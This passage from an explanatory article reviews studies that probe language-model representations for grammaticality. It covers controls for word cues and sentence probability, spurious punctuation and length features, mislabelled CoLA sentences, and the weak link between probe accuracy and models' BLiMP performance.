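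This correction removes the word cue at the position where the probe reads, but not information about earlier words that attention may have carried there. For example, when the probe reads the final full stop, the correction subtracts the average for full stops, but the vector can still reveal that the sentence contained "itself".

As a control, Li and Kim trained probes on the token just before the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. These probes scored within three points of probes trained on shuffled labels. In many pairs, however, the two sentences are identical up to that point, so a left-to-right model gives both the same vector and no probe could tell them apart. The control is informative only for pairs that differ before that point.

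The transfer results are stronger evidence. Li and Kim trained a probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on the 67 BLiMP sets. They counted a set as a success if the probe was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the gap was at least five points. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. But even for the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy.

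Li and Kim also trained probes on one BLiMP set at a time and tested them on the others. At the final token, probes were 6.6 points more accurate on sets about the same grammatical phenomenon than on the rest. Accuracy was also higher when the two sets shared more words or had sentences of similar length. These effects were small, and accuracy remained well above chance after Li and Kim controlled for them statistically, so surface similarity explains some of the probes' accuracy but not most of it.

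### Grammaticality or probability

Even a probe that ignores individual words could be measuring how likely the sentence is, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. In the May study, the rank correlation between probe scores and sentence probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and test set. The researchers could also predict the probability from the same vectors, explaining 51% to 73% of its variation. The vectors therefore contain information about the probability, and the correlations alone do not rule out that the probe uses some of it.

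Li and Kim tested this more directly by reversing the usual association in the training data. They took grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that learned probability from these examples would label improbable sentences grammatical and do worse than chance on ordinary test data. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so probability cannot be the main thing these probes detect.

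The May study also found that probability separates plausible sentences from less plausible ones better than its grammaticality probe does, in pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical. Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on a set in which every sentence, grammatical or not, combines verbs with unsuitable nouns. The probes lost an average of 1.1 points on this set, which agrees with the modest losses of the probes tested on nonsense sentences.

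The two studies differ on whether a probe is better than probability at choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair. In the May study, the probe usually does better. Li and Kim's probe ranges from 13.4 points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, with higher results for larger models. The methods probably explain the difference, because the May study fitted a more flexible classifier and picked the best layer for each model, while Li and Kim always used the last layer.

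### Punctuation, length and wrong labels

Transfer tests show that a probe has learned something general, but not which cue it uses when it fails. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*) searched for such cues in 113 binary classification datasets. For each dataset, they found the Gemma-2-9B sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted the label at the last token and had a language model describe what activates it.

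In one dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature separates the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so the last token, which the probe reads, partly reveals the label. The right baseline is a lookup table that predicts the label from the final token alone. Removing final spaces and punctuation would also show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on them.

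Kantamneni and colleagues list several other suspicious cases. A feature that they link to text length predicts the label in three news datasets with AUCs of about 0.99. In a dataset of questions about causes, a feature for questions beginning with "Why" has an AUC of 0.95. A feature for strings of numbers identifies headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78.

The search also found doubtful labels in CoLA, one of the test sets for the grammaticality probes. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text was active on sentences that CoLA labels grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority answer differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. In the original check of the dataset, English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

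The true share of wrong labels is probably below 25%. One of the disputed sentences ends with "and seduce Ishtar he did", an unusual word order that linguists generally accept as grammatical. The judges may have mistaken rare sentences for ungrammatical ones, the same confusion the grammaticality studies try to exclude. Wrong labels still matter for those studies because they limit the score even a perfect probe could reach on CoLA.

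Kantamneni and colleagues found the same problems with simple methods. They ran a logistic regression probe for detecting ChatGPT's texts over millions of tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. When a logistic regression probe's predictions differed from the CoLA labels, the sentences were also mostly ungrammatical. However, the autoencoder feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels the three judges rejected.

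Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best probe for each dataset. Adding autoencoder probes to the five standard options slightly lowered the average test score. Autoencoder probes seemed more useful when they could draw on every token of a text, beating the last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets. But their share of wins fell to 8.7% when the researchers switched to a baseline that also used every token and learned how much weight to give each one.

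### Probe accuracy and the model's behaviour

If a probe passes all these checks and clearly beats every word baseline, the vectors contain information that the word does not supply, but the model may not use it. For example, suppose a vector has two numbers, a and b, where a records whether the nearest noun is plural and b records whether the subject is plural. Suppose also that later layers use only a to choose between "know" and "knows".

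On the four farmer sentences, a probe that reads b predicts the correct verb form every time, while a single-token baseline is right half the time. The model picks the wrong verb all four times because it makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. The probe's 50-point margin is real, but b has no effect on what the model writes. Comparing the probe with the baseline can't show this, because neither involves the model's output.

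In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between probe accuracy and preference for grammatical sentences in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. To reduce the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's static embedding from its contextual vector. They then compared each model's probe accuracy on BLiMP's grammatical sentences with how often the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

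Models with better probe scores did not do significantly better on BLiMP as a whole. The p-values for the three probes were 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998, and probe accuracy explained at most 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, after adjustment for chance. Of BLiMP's 13 types of grammatical rule, only agreement between words like "themselves" and their subjects had scores significantly linked to probe accuracy, and only for two of the three probes.

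Even that link may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words' static embeddings, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This task doesn't involve sentence structure, yet the probe's accuracy significantly predicted how well models handle irregular word forms.

They next checked whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as that between a verb and its subject, in single sentences from four difficult sets. In three of the sets, the probe's success on this link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which is about what unrelated outcomes would give. For example, if the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model gets 70% of pairs right, they would agree by chance 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

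Agarwal and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a model's grammar by tests of its behaviour. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the structure the probes find. Most of the 32 models score between 78% and 86% on BLiMP, and a weak relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The models might also all use the structure to a similar extent and differ in BLiMP accuracy for other reasons.

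To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes, as Bau and colleagues did with tense neurons in translation models. In the rule study, switching off the attention heads that seemed to combine the most information lowered Gemma3-12B-IT's accuracy on mathematical word problems more than switching off random heads. This shows that those heads matter for such problems, but the researchers did not alter the directions that their rule probe had found. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing what a probe had identified changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.
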